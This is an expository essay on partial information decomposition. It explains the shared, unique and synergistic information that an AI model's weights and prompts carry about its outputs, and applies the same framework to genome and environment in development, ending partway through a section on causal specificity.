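# Partial information decomposition of genome and environment, and of an AI model's weights and prompts

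## The question and the information theory it needs

Partial information decomposition (PID) divides up the information that two or more sources carry about an outcome. Some of that information may be available from either source alone, some from only one of them, and some only from both together. Williams and Beer proposed the framework in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), and biologists have since suggested using it to separate what genome and environment contribute to an organism. An AI language model's outputs also depend on two sources, its training and the text it reads in use, which raises the question of whether PID can measure how much the outputs depend on each.

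When a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, a model can answer Warsaw, from its training, or London, from the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) built 47,299 prompts of this kind, covering 218 countries, and ran them on 31 models. On average, the models gave the memorized capital about 30% of the time, and larger models tended to give it more often. But rewording the question while leaving the false statement unchanged could shift that rate by 80 percentage points or more within a single model.

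Counting which source wins is a reasonable start, but it doesn't measure how much each source contributes. A model that answers London still needed its training to read English and to treat the first sentence as relevant to the second. When the prompt correctly says Warsaw and the model answers Warsaw, there is no conflict to count. And sometimes the prompt wins because the model has no memorized answer to override. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked who wrote certain books, with no false statement in the prompt, several of the smaller models got none right.

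A language model is a network of connected units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), training repeatedly adjusts these numbers in response to examples (the training data), first in a long pre-training stage on billions or trillions of pieces of text and other material, then in a shorter post-training stage that refines the result. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and the model computes its output from them and the prompt. "Prompt" here means everything the model reads in use, including system instructions (standing orders from whoever runs the service), retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation. W stands for the weights, P for the prompt and Y for the output. W and P are the sources, and Y is the target, which the sources give information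 about.

### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable. If an outcome y has probability p(y), its surprise is log₂(1/p(y)), so that a certain outcome has surprise 0, a one-in-two outcome has surprise 1 and a one-in-four outcome has surprise 2. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, which *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) explains as the single yes/no question needed to learn the result ("Did the coin come up heads?"). A coin that lands heads three times in four has an entropy of 0.81 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 bits.

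Mutual information is the average reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone learns X. Timme and Lapish describe two linked coins. Each is fair by itself, but they come up both heads 40% of the time and both tails 40% of the time, and they disagree only in the remaining 20%. Before you see the first coin, the second has an entropy of 1 bit. Afterwards you face an 80/20 gamble, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.28 bits. That may look small for a clue that lets you guess right four times in five, but you would have been right half the time anyway. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it is 0 exactly when the two variables are independent.

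Conditional mutual information is the mutual information between two variables when a person already has a third:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Suppose a friend flips a fair coin and writes the result on two slips of paper. Either slip gives you 1 bit about the coin. If you have already read one slip, the other gives you 0 bits. Here the extra knowledge lowers the mutual information, but Banerjee (2025), in *Unique Information Through the Lens of Channel Ordering*, points out that it can also raise it, and an example of that comes shortly. Conditional mutual information also provides a way to build up the total in two steps, the chain rule:

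I(W,P;Y) = I(W;Y) + I(P;Y|W)

The left side is the information that the weights and prompt together carry about the output. It equals the information the weights carry alone plus whatever the prompt adds once the weights are known. If the model picks its words partly at random, as language models often do, this total is smaller than H(Y), because some uncertainty about the output remains even when both sources are known.

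All of these quantities describe variation over a stated probability distribution, not a single event. Once a coin has landed heads, no uncertainty remains; the 1 bit measured the uncertainty over the results the coin could have given. Williams and Beer stress the same point about mutual information. Because it is an average over outcomes, two sources can carry the same number of bits while informing us about different outcomes.

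When one AI model runs on a thousand prompts, its weights never vary, so W has an entropy of 0 and I(W;Y) is 0, even though the model could not produce any output without its weights. To get a nonzero value, someone has to specify a population of models, meaning a set of models with a probability for each, and a distribution of prompts to go with it. Changing either one may change the number of bits. Mutual information can therefore measure how much learning which model ran reduces our uncertainty about the answer across these models and prompts, but not how much of a particular answer, such as "London", came from training.

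*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures prompts and weights on a common scale: the bits each saves a model on held-out queries, which are test questions kept back from it. The expected saving from either source equals the information stored about the query, plus a correction to the model's initial predictions about outputs, minus a loss because the model uses the stored information imperfectly. The measure is meant for deciding when material held in context should move into the weights. But the savings from prompts and weights may overlap, and the size of the overlap can't be calculated from the two separate figures.

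### Why the two amounts do not add up

The terms I(W;Y) and I(P;Y) often don't sum to I(W,P;Y). Their sum can be larger or smaller, so the obvious way to divide the credit, which is to report the two terms as the two contributions, often doesn't work.

It falls short for exclusive-or, a logical operation that gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. *Bits and Pieces* (Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh, 2020) works through an example with two independent coin flips. The coins match in two of the four equally likely combinations, so the odds on the result start out even. If you learn that the first coin came up heads, the result is 0 if the second is also heads and 1 if it is tails, so the odds are still even. The first coin alone therefore gives you 0 bits about the result, and by the same reasoning so does the second. If you learn both, you know the result for certain, which is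 1 bit.

Suppose half the models in a population repeat the yes or no in their prompt and the other half reverse it. Half the prompts contain a yes and half contain a no, and every model gets every prompt. Knowing only the model or only the prompt doesn't help predict the output, but knowing both determines it. I(W;Y) and I(P;Y) are therefore 0 bits, while I(W,P;Y) is 1 bit. Training and prompting both matter here, even though each alone gives no information about the output.

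Adding the information from each source gives too large a total when the sources are identical. Suppose a developer trains half the models to answer in French and always prompts them to use French, and does the same with English for the other half. Let Y be the language of the answer. Learning either the kind of model or the prompt gives you 1 bit about Y. Learning both still gives you 1 bit, because the second source repeats the first, but the separate amounts add to 2 bits.

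*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast with two letters. In one case, one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, so each is useless alone. In the other case, both letters contain the same plain message.

### The four parts and their three equations

Williams and Beer proposed dividing the information from each source into pieces. Gutknecht and colleagues give a simple argument for how many pieces there should be. Any piece of the information that the two sources jointly carry about the output may or may not belong to what the weights alone supply, and may or may not belong to what the prompt alone supplies, so there are four possible combinations.

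| Part | Available from the weights alone? | Available from the prompt alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Yes | Yes |
| Information unique to the weights | Yes | No |
| Information unique to the prompt | No | Yes |
| Synergistic information | No | No |

Many authors call shared information "redundant" and synergistic information "complementary". The French and English models are an example of purely shared information, and the models that repeat or reverse are an example of purely synergistic information. Models that ignore the prompt but differ from one another in their answers would be an example of purely unique information.

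Three equations tie the parts to quantities that ordinary information theory already defines:

I(W;Y) = Shared + Unique to W

I(P;Y) = Shared + Unique to P

I(W,P;Y) = Shared + Unique to W + Unique to P + Synergistic

The number of parts grows quickly with the number of sources, from 18 for three sources to more than 5 × 10²² for eight. This is a good practical reason to start by bundling everything a model reads into one variable, P.

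The equations explain why the simple sum goes wrong. I(W;Y) + I(P;Y) counts the shared information twice and leaves the synergistic information out. They also dispose of a tempting repair, which is to hold the prompt fixed and call I(W;Y|P) the weights' own contribution. Subtract the second equation from the third, apply the chain rule, and you get

I(W;Y|P) = Unique to W + Synergistic

The conditional mutual information I(W;Y|P) removes what the prompt P already supplies about the answer Y, but it counts all of the synergy as the contribution of the weights W. In the exclusive-or case, I(W;Y|P) and I(P;Y|W) are each 1 bit, so the separate contributions of the weights and the prompt add up to 2 bits, although the answer contains only 1 bit.

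Before 2010, the usual measure for cases like these was interaction information, I(W,P;Y) − I(W;Y) − I(P;Y). It is +1 for exclusive-or and −1 for identical sources. In terms of the four parts, it equals synergistic minus shared information, so the two offset each other when a system has both, as Williams and Beer pointed out. In one of their examples, the sources supply half a bit of each, and the interaction information is 0, the same as if they supplied neither.

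An experiment can estimate the left-hand sides of the three equations, but this doesn't determine the size of each part because the right-hand sides contain four unknowns. If no part can be negative, the equations sometimes still determine the sizes. Shared information is then at most the smaller of I(W;Y) and I(P;Y), and at least their sum minus I(W,P;Y). For exclusive-or, the upper bound is 0, so there is no shared or unique information and the whole bit must be synergistic. For identical sources, both bounds are 1, so the whole bit must be shared.

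Suppose the weights W fix the language of an answer Y (French or English) and the prompt P fixes its topic (one of two), with all four combinations equally likely. Then I(W;Y) = 1 bit, I(P;Y) = 1 bit and I(W,P;Y) = 2 bits. Intuitively, each source has 1 bit of unique information, and Banerjee gives the abstract version of this example to illustrate unique information.

Suppose instead that both sources contain the result of one common coin flip, and that each also contains the result of its own private flip. The output reports the common flip and whether the two private flips match. The weights alone give 1 bit, because they reveal the common flip but nothing about the match. The prompt alone gives 1 bit for the same reason, and together they give 2. These are the same three figures as for language and topic, but here it seems natural to say that 1 bit is shared, 1 bit is synergistic and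 nothing is unique. The equations are consistent with both accounts, since they hold for any amount of shared information s from 0 to 1 bit, with 1 − s unique to each source and s synergistic.

The equations need one more definition. To tell these two cases apart, it must use more than the three totals, for example the probabilities that link each source separately to the output. Banerjee notes that the equations leave "only a single degree of freedom", so a measure of any one kind of information (shared, unique or synergistic) determines the rest. Williams and Beer supplied a measure of shared information along with the framework. The framework lasted, but the measure drew objections almost at once. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010, with no consensus on which is best.

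## How shared, unique and synergistic information are calculated

The three equations have four unknowns, but they can be solved once unique information is defined. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) gives a widely used definition, called the BROJA measure after its five authors' initials.

### The BROJA measure step by step

The conditional mutual information I(W;Y|P) contains the information unique to the weights, but it also contains all of the synergy. BROJA strips out as much synergy as possible by changing which weights go with which prompts, while leaving each source's own relationship to the output alone. There are four steps:

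1. Make two tables of probabilities, one for the weights and the output, and one for the prompt and the output.
2. Consider every joint distribution Q of weights, prompt and output that agrees with both tables. The real distribution is one of these. In the others, weights and prompts pair up differently.
3. Calculate the conditional mutual information I_Q(W;Y|P) under each Q. The smallest value is the information unique to the weights.
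4. Get the other parts from the three equations. Shared information is I(W;Y) minus the information unique to W. Information unique to P is I(P;Y) minus the shared information. Whatever then remains of I(W,P;Y) is synergistic.

In symbols, step 3 is:

Unique to W = min I_Q(W;Y|P), over every Q that agrees with both tables

Starting from I(P;Y|W) instead gives the same four parts, because the same Q minimises both quantities. Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that none of the parts can be negative.

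You can do the search by hand in small cases, but it usually takes a computer. The problem is convex (shaped like a bowl), so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum, but it can still go wrong if the bowl is nearly flat in some direction. For three independent coin flips, Bertschinger and colleagues report that a standard Mathematica routine didn't always find the true minimum. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) provides an algorithm designed for the problem. Larger experiments also make the search larger. The number of directions in which Q can vary is at most outputs × (models − 1) × (prompts − 1), which is 57,942 for 30 models, 1,000 prompts and a yes/no output.

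### The AND gate

Suppose half the models in a population can write Polish, and half the prompts ask for an answer in Polish. Every model gets every prompt, and an answer is in Polish only if the prompt asks for it and the model can write it. Let W be 1 if the model can write Polish, P be 1 if the prompt asks for Polish, and Y be 1 if the answer is in Polish, with each being 0 otherwise. Y is then the logical AND of W and P, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. This is a standard test case called the AND gate.

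A quarter of the answers are in Polish, so H(Y) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits. The model and the prompt together determine the language, so I(W,P;Y) is also 0.811 bits. If you know only which kind of model ran, you have no uncertainty left when it can't write Polish and 1 bit when it can, because the odds are then even. The average is 0.5 bits, so I(W;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. By the same reasoning, I(P;Y) is 0.311 bits.

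The two tables from step 1 leave Q very little freedom. Polish answers always have W = 1 and P = 1, and they have a total probability of 1/4. Among the other answers, W = 1 has a total probability of 1/4, and so does P = 1. All that can change is how often these two coincide. Call that probability a, which can be anything from 0 to 1/4:

| Model can write Polish (W) | Prompt asks for Polish (P) | Answer in Polish (Y) | Real probability | Probability under Q |
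|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 + a |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 − a |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 − a |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | a |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Step 3 asks how much W adds for someone who already knows P. When the prompt doesn't ask for Polish, W adds nothing. When it does, which is half the time, the result depends on a:

- At a = 0, the real distribution, W settles the matter and adds 1 bit. The average over all prompts is 0.5 bits.
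- At a = 1/8, the average is 0.156 bits.
- At a = 1/4, every request for Polish goes to a model that can write it, and half of these requests get a Polish answer. Knowing W adds nothing to knowing P, so the average is 0 bits.

The minimum is 0, so the weights have no unique information. Step 4 gives 0.311 − 0 = 0.311 bits of shared information, 0.311 − 0.311 = 0 bits unique to the prompt, and 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits of synergy.

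The synergy is intuitive, since a Polish answer needs both the right model and the right prompt. The shared information is more surprising because the models and prompts are independent, so it can't come from a correlation between them. It must come from the way the gate combines them. Researchers call this mechanistic redundancy.

### The argument from decisions

*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains the reasoning behind BROJA with an example in which Alice has access to one of the sources. If her source has unique information, she must be able to prove that she knows something the other source can't supply.

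Bertschinger and colleagues define unique information using decision problems. Suppose Alice learns which model ran and Bob learns the prompt. Each then chooses an action, such as a bet, and receives a reward that depends on the action and the output. The weights have unique information if, for at least one set of actions and rewards, Alice's best strategy earns more on average than Bob's.

In the AND gate, Alice can't win this contest. When the answer is in Polish, she and Bob both see a 1. When it isn't, each of them sees a 1 a third of the time. So Bob can use any strategy Alice uses and earn the same on average.

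The statistician David Blackwell proved that Bob can do at least as well as Alice in every decision problem exactly when he could imitate her clue by adding random noise to his own. BROJA gives the weights zero unique information in exactly these cases.

Decision problems show only whether unique information is zero, not how large it is otherwise. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and to measure the amount they assume that unique information depends only on the two tables from step 1. They think this is reasonable because the tables also determine what Alice and Bob can each earn. If the assumption is right, the amount of unique information is the same under every Q, and only the synergy changes. I_Q(W;Y|P) is the sum of the two, and synergy can't be negative, so the unique information can't exceed the smallest value found in step 3.

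BROJA takes this upper limit as the answer. This is a further choice, equivalent to assuming that the two tables alone can never prove that synergy is present. Bertschinger and colleagues consider this assumption natural because synergy is supposed to depend on the joint distribution of all three variables.

Critics have mostly objected to the assumption about the two tables. Liardi and colleagues describe two objections. The first is that the search can add correlations that the sources don't really have. In the AND gate, for example, the chosen Q makes W and P always equal. The second is that these decision problems are too restrictive, and that the assumption fails in a wider class of games.

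### What every non-negative measure must agree on

You can put limits on each part of the AND gate's information without choosing a measure. If the shared information is s bits, the three equations give each source 0.311 − s bits of unique information and leave 0.189 + s bits of synergy. If no part can be negative, the shared information and each source's unique information must be between 0 and 0.311 bits, and the synergy must be between 0.189 and 0.5 bits. BROJA gives the highest possible values for shared information (0.311 bits) and synergy (0.5 bits), and no unique information.

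Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, compare several measures along this range:

| Measure | Shared | Unique to each source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Dependency measure | 0.082 | 0.230 | 0.270 |
| BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Minimum mutual information | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

Hi-Fi began as a way to rank the features that a prediction depends on. When adapted to information, it always gives the smallest shared information possible without making any term negative. Minimum mutual information always gives the largest, which is the smaller of I(W;Y) and I(P;Y).

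The dependency measure, from James and colleagues, lies in between. For the AND gate, it assumes that the output is the only link between the two sources. Each source keeps its real relationship to the output, but once you know the output, you learn nothing more about one source from the other. W and P would then agree two times in three, and the measure's value is their resulting mutual information, 0.082 bits.

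Van Santen and colleagues show that these measures differ in how much of the real distribution they hold fixed. Hi-Fi holds all of it fixed, BROJA only the two tables, and minimum mutual information only the two amounts I(W;Y) and I(P;Y). Holding less fixed never lowers the shared information and often raises it.

For the AND gate, the authors consider both ends of the range defensible. Each source carries 0.311 bits about the output, and the three totals don't determine whether these are the same bits. In other examples, one end is easier to defend. Suppose the output is a fair coin flip and each source is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time, with independent errors. The two sources are equally useful for any bet on the output, yet Hi-Fi gives each of them 0.211 bits of unique information, while BROJA gives them none.

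The choice of measure often matters in practice. In 800 random distributions, BROJA typically gave a value at the top of the range when the variables had two values each, and about 63% of the way up when they had three. The dependency measure usually gave a value less than a quarter of the way up.

Some conclusions hold for every non-negative measure, however. If I(W,P;Y) is larger than I(W;Y) + I(P;Y), there must be synergy. If I(W;Y) is larger than I(P;Y), the weights' unique information must be at least the difference between the two. Whether the weaker source has any unique information usually depends on the measure. All the measures agree only if one source carries no information about the output, or none beyond what the other carries.

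### Williams and Beer's measure and the two-bit copy

Williams and Beer's original measure works through the outcomes one at a time. For each outcome y, it calculates the specific information each source provides, meaning how much the source raises the probability of y, in bits, averaged over the values the source takes when y occurs:

I(W;Y=y) = Σ p(w|y) log₂[p(y|w)/p(y)]

It then takes the smaller of the two sources' values and averages over the outcomes:

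Shared = Σ p(y) min{I(W;Y=y), I(P;Y=y)}

In the AND gate, a Polish answer means that W was 1. W = 1 doubles the probability of a Polish answer from 1/4 to 1/2, so W provides 1 bit of specific information about that answer. For a non-Polish answer, W provides 0.082 bits on average. The prompt provides the same amounts, so the smaller value for each answer is also the same, and the shared information is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits.

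Williams and Beer's measure must agree with BROJA on the AND gate. Like BROJA, it depends only on the two tables, and Bertschinger and colleagues prove that no non-negative measure of this kind can give less shared information than BROJA. For the AND gate it can't give more either, because the unique information would then be negative.

The two measures disagree when the weights fix the language of an answer, the prompt fixes its topic, and all four combinations of language and topic are equally likely. Researchers call this the two-bit copy because the output copies two independent bits. If the answer is in French and about history, learning the language raises the probability of that combination from 1/4 to 1/2, which provides 1 bit of information. Learning the topic does the same. This holds for every combination, so Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit of shared information, no unique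 information and 1 bit of synergy.

Harder, Salge and Polani objected that one source reveals only the language and the other only the topic, so the two share no information. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, describe the complaint as being that the measure confuses the same amount of information with the same information. To fix this, Harder and colleagues proposed the identity property, which requires that when the output is a list of the two sources, their shared information equals their mutual information. For independent sources, this is 0.

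BROJA has this property. In the two-bit copy, only one Q agrees with both tables, because the output contains the values of both sources. The search therefore has only that Q to consider, and BROJA assigns each source 1 bit of unique information.

BROJA also distinguishes this case from the other one with the same totals, and gives the intuitive answer in both. In the other case, each source contains a common coin flip and a private one, and the output reports the common flip and whether the two private flips match. The two sources have identical tables, so BROJA gives 1 bit of shared information, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information.

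The objection isn't decisive, though. Liardi and colleagues point out that you could rename the four combinations of language and topic A, B, C and D. Information theory normally treats names as irrelevant, but with these names it's less obvious that the sources reveal separate things. Learning the language narrows four possibilities to two, and so does learning the topic. Whether the two sources share any information depends on how shared information is defined.

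### Pointwise measures

The measures so far average over many answers, which can hide what happened in each one. An example from Finn and Lizier fits models and prompts well. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. Half the time, the model has memorized the answer and the prompt leaves it out. The other half, the prompt supplies the answer and the model hasn't memorized it. The output is always correct, and exactly one source supplies the answer each time, so you might expect each source to provide half a bit of unique information.

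BROJA instead gives half a bit of shared information and half a bit of synergy. Alice and Bob each know the answer half the time, so neither can earn more than the other on average, even though they never know it at the same time.

Pointwise measures apply to single events. They start from the pointwise information that a source's value w gives about the outcome y that actually occurred:

i(w;y) = log₂[p(y|w)/p(y)]

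The pointwise mutual information i(w;y) is negative when w makes the actual outcome less likely. If a prompt asks for Polish and the model can't write it, the prompt alone lowers the probability of the non-Polish answer from 3/4 to 1/2, so its pointwise information about that answer is −0.585 bits. The average of i(w;y) over all events is the mutual information, which is never negative, but the parts of a pointwise decomposition can be negative even on average. Pointwise results, like the averages, depend on the chosen population of models and distribution of prompts.

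The shared-exclusions measure, from Makkeh and colleagues, treats shared information as what two observers both know. In the earlier example of an answer in French about history, one observer knows that the answer is in French and the other knows that it is about history, so both know that it is in French or about history. This rules out one of the four combinations and raises the probability of the actual one from 1/4 to 1/3. The shared information is therefore log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, which lies between BROJA's 0 and Williams and Beer's 1.

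The knowledge both observers have can also mislead them. In the example of models that repeat or reverse a yes or no in their prompt, suppose a repeating model gets a yes and answers yes. Both observers know that the model repeats or the prompt contains a yes. Three combinations of model and prompt fit this, and only one leads to a yes. The probability of the actual answer therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the shared information is −0.585 bits. Each source then has +0.585 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.415 bits. A non-negative measure would have to give 1 bit of synergy and zero shared and unique information.

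Pointwise measures also give different results from one another. For the AND gate, shared exclusions gives 0.12 bits of shared information, and Ince's measure, which counts the changes in surprise common to both sources, gives about 0.10. Finn and Lizier's measure gives 0.56 bits, which is more than either source carries about the output, so the unique information for each source is −0.25 bits.

Matthias and colleagues argue that negative parts are acceptable if they have a coherent interpretation, such as misinformation, and that anyone proposing a measure that allows them must supply one. That standard seems fair, but a negative part is hard to use to measure how much an output depends on training. It makes more sense as showing whether knowing the model would have led someone towards the actual output or away from it.

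### Properties that can't all hold

Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against about 20 properties that researchers have proposed. BROJA satisfies 16, the most of any measure, and Ince's measure satisfies 5, the fewest. Ten measures guarantee that no part is negative when there are two sources. Thirteen give no shared information in the two-bit copy. Counting properties doesn't identify the best measure, since some matter more than others and several imply one another. These are the results for the main measures discussed here:

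| Measure | No negative parts with two sources | Nothing shared in the two-bit copy | Depends only on the two tables | Chain rule for the output | Works for three or more sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| BROJA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dependency measure | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ince | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Finn and Lizier | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
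| Shared exclusions | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No measure could have every property, because some of them contradict one another. One contradiction already arises with two sources. Matthias and colleagues prove that three requirements, each of which ordinary mutual information meets, can't all hold for a decomposition:

- No part is negative.
- Renaming or reordering the output changes nothing.
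- The output has a chain rule. If it has two components, the shared information about the whole is the shared information about one component, plus the shared information about the other once the first is known.

The proof uses two independent coin flips, W and P. The output consists of W itself and X, which records whether the coins differ. If the calculation starts with W, the coins share no information about it, because P is independent of W. Once W is known, the W coin provides no further information about X, so the coins share none about X either, and the total is 0 bits. If the calculation starts with X, the coins share no information about it, because neither coin alone provides any. But once X is known, each coin determines W completely, so they share 1 bit about W, and the total is 1 bit. The total therefore depends on the order in which the components are considered, even though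 the output is the same.

Any two of the three requirements are compatible. BROJA gives up the chain rule, while shared exclusions and Finn and Lizier's measure keep it and allow negative parts. Liardi and colleagues independently prove a similar result and point out that without the chain rule, researchers can't analyse an output one component at a time and add up the results. This affects language models, which write their answers one piece at a time. Without the chain rule, the shared information about a whole answer generally isn't the sum of the shared information about each successive word.

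Another contradiction, which needs at least three sources, arises from three requirements: no part is negative, renaming the output changes nothing, and independent sources share nothing about an output that simply lists them. Rauh and colleagues found it in 2014, and Matthias and colleagues have since proved it from weaker assumptions. Suppose two sources are independent coin flips, a third records whether they differ, and the output lists all three. Any two of the sources are independent and determine the third, so the output is a renamed copy of those two, and they share nothing about it. Each source carries 1 bit, so the total should be at least 3 bits, but it is only 2 because the third source adds nothing to the coins. With only two sources, BROJA meets all three requirements.

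Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that for three or more sources the problem lies in the antichain lattice itself, the standard list of parts, which classifies information by which groups of sources can supply it. They construct two systems, each with three sources and three output bits. In both systems, each output bit is available from one source alone, or from the other two sources together. On the natural reading of the labels, both systems have the same three parts of 1 bit each. But in one system the output bits are independent, so the total is 3 bits. In the other, the third output bit records whether the first two differ, so the total is only 2 bits. The parts don't determine the total because the list doesn't include relationships among the output's own components.

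Lyu and colleagues conclude that a decomposition for three or more sources needs extra structure to record such relationships. Matthias and colleagues would rather keep the rule that the parts add up to the total, because without it the result isn't a decomposition and the names of the parts aren't justified. But if the rule is kept, some part in at least one of the two systems must have a value that doesn't fit the natural reading of its label.

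This is another reason to treat everything a model reads as one source. If researchers separate the system instructions from the user's message, they have three sources, counting the weights, and these results apply. With two sources, the known theorems rule out much less. Liardi and colleagues find that, if Williams and Beer's basic requirements hold, the chain rule for the output is the only property on their list that must be given up.

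### Different measures for different questions

Defenders of PID reply that the measures give different values because they quantify different things. Matthias and colleagues note that shared information can mean either identical content or what several observers all know. The two-bit copy has none of the first kind and 0.415 bits of the second. Both meanings are legitimate, and a measure of one shouldn't be expected to give the same number as a measure of the other.

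Liardi and colleagues suggest choosing a measure to suit the problem. If the parts are meant to be amounts of information someone could transmit or use, they shouldn't be negative. If the question is how observations change beliefs about particular events, a pointwise measure may fit better. Researchers with small or noisy samples need a measure that changes only slightly when the probabilities change slightly, which rules out Ince's. The choice also depends on whether the sources are like partial views of something that already exists or like contributors that jointly produce it.

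Weights and prompts together produce the output, while the decision-theoretic argument for BROJA treats them as clues to it. This doesn't make BROJA wrong, but it affects what its results mean. In the AND gate, zero unique information means that knowing the model gives no advantage over knowing the prompt when betting on the answer's language. The model's ability to write Polish still makes a difference, because without it there would be no Polish answers.

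The defence works best when researchers choose a measure before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick the measure that gives the result they want. For the AND gate, Hi-Fi gives training 0.311 bits of unique information, while BROJA gives it 0. If researchers also published the limits set by non-negativity, readers could see how much of the result comes from the data and how much from the choice of measure.

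## Genome and environment as two sources of information about an organism

In 2020 the mathematician Jürgen Jost, who helped develop the BROJA measure, proposed using PID to analyse how organisms develop. The two sources are the inherited genome and everything the environment contributes, and the target is the resulting organism. Jost argues that evolution should favour the synergistic part of the decomposition, but he doesn't calculate any of the four parts from biological data.

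### What a genome can leave out

A virus can have a very small genome because it needs only enough information to get a host cell to copy its genes and make its proteins. The genome doesn't need to describe how the cell does this. Jost thinks other organisms are similar because they grow by using materials, energy and physical processes that their DNA doesn't describe.

From this, Jost argues that shared information is superfluous in the genome, because a genome doesn't need to encode what the environment can supply. He also expects little information to be unique to the genome, since little in an organism develops independently of its surroundings. That leaves synergistic information, which he calls complementary. He postulates that the main tendency of evolution is to increase complementary information, because this makes the best use of what the environment can provide.

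If Jost is right, biologists can't evaluate most genetic information without knowing the environment in which the organism will develop, live and reproduce. In the extreme case of exclusive-or, the genome alone gives 0 bits about the organism, but the genome and environment together determine it. Jost therefore recommends conditioning on the environment's contributions when assessing the role of DNA. The result, I(genome; organism | environment), equals the genome's unique information plus the synergy.

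Jost sees a parallel inside the cell. Coding information in DNA specifies the composition of a protein, and regulatory information affects which proteins a cell makes, when, and how much of each. The regulatory information comes partly from other stretches of DNA, but also from proteins, RNA, and signals inside and outside the cell. Cells can also splice the RNA copy of a gene, cutting out some pieces and joining the rest, so one stretch of DNA can give several products. Neither the stretch of DNA nor the regulation determines the product alone.

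He warns that in both cases a decomposition is meaningful only at a specific point in the process, because the processes in a cell affect one another through feedback loops. For example, a protein may be the target at one moment and part of a source at the next.

### Objections to the postulate

The argument about shared information works best when the genome would hold a spare copy of something the environment reliably supplies. But information can be shared without either source copying the other. Suppose a plant flowers only if it carries a certain gene variant and has been through a cold winter. Half the plants carry the variant, and half of each group get a cold winter. This is the AND gate again, so BROJA gives some shared information as well as synergy, even though the variant carries no information about the winter and the plant can't flower without it.

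Suppose the variant is useful and spreads until every plant has it. Flowering then depends only on the winter, so the genome carries 0 bits about flowering and the synergy also falls to 0, even though every plant now uses the winter cold in the way Jost has in mind. For the postulate to hold, it would have to be defined over a wider set of genomes than those that survive, for example by including harmful mutations, but Jost doesn't specify such a set.

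A real duplicate can also be useful if both sources are unreliable. *Inherited Representations are Read in Development* (Shea, 2013) describes models by Leimar and colleagues in which a species can take either of two forms. A developmental switch determines the form using a genetic cue, an environmental cue or both. The switch evolves to give more weight to the more reliable cue, and in some conditions it evolves to use both permanently.

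To see why both might be worth having, suppose an organism will face either warm or cool conditions, with equal probability. Each cue is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. One cue gives 0.531 bits about the conditions and the two together give 0.742. When the cues agree, they are right about 99% of the time, and when they disagree, the odds are even. BROJA classifies 0.531 bits as shared and the extra 0.211 as synergistic. So the genetic cue adds something here even though it mostly repeats the environmental one. (The target in this example is the conditions rather than the organism, but if the organism's form follows the cues, the reliability of the cues affects how well it fits.)

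Some traits seem to have evolved in the opposite direction from the one Jost expects. Skin normally forms calluses in response to friction, but ostriches hatch with calluses in two places where their skin will later touch the ground, before any friction there. Shea adopts the biologist Conrad Waddington's explanation that selection favoured genes that start callus formation without friction. In a population where some birds still hatched without calluses, the genome would carry unique information about whether a bird had them at hatching.

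In aphids, this can vary even for a single trait. Shea reports that some females develop wings in response to signs that their host plant is deteriorating, while in some males the difference between winged and wingless forms is genetic. Jost could accept all these cases as exceptions, since he proposes only a main tendency, but supporting even that tendency would take measurements across many traits and lineages.

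### Causal specificity and the choice of distribution

Mutual information alone can't show that a gene or an environment caused anything. Shea gives the example of a species that grows as a bush on cool mountainsides and as a tree in warm valleys. If the mountain and valley plants had different genes, those genes could cause the difference in shape, and shape could still match temperature perfectly in the wild. Moving seeds between the sites would help settle the question.

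Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, build this kind of intervention into their measure. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if intervening on X would change Y under some background conditions. The specificity of X for Y is then the mutual information between them when an experimenter sets X:

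Specificity = H(Y) − H(Y|X̂)

The hat marks a variable set by intervention. Unlike ordinary mutual information, this measure can differ between the two directions. For example, changing a DNA sequence can change a protein's amino acids, but changing the amino acids does not change the DNA.

The measure distinguishes causes that allow fine control from causes that merely need to be present. Calcott and colleagues compare a radio's tuning dial with its on/off switch. Both affect what you hear, but the dial is much more specific. Philosophers have often treated DNA as a specific cause, like the dial.

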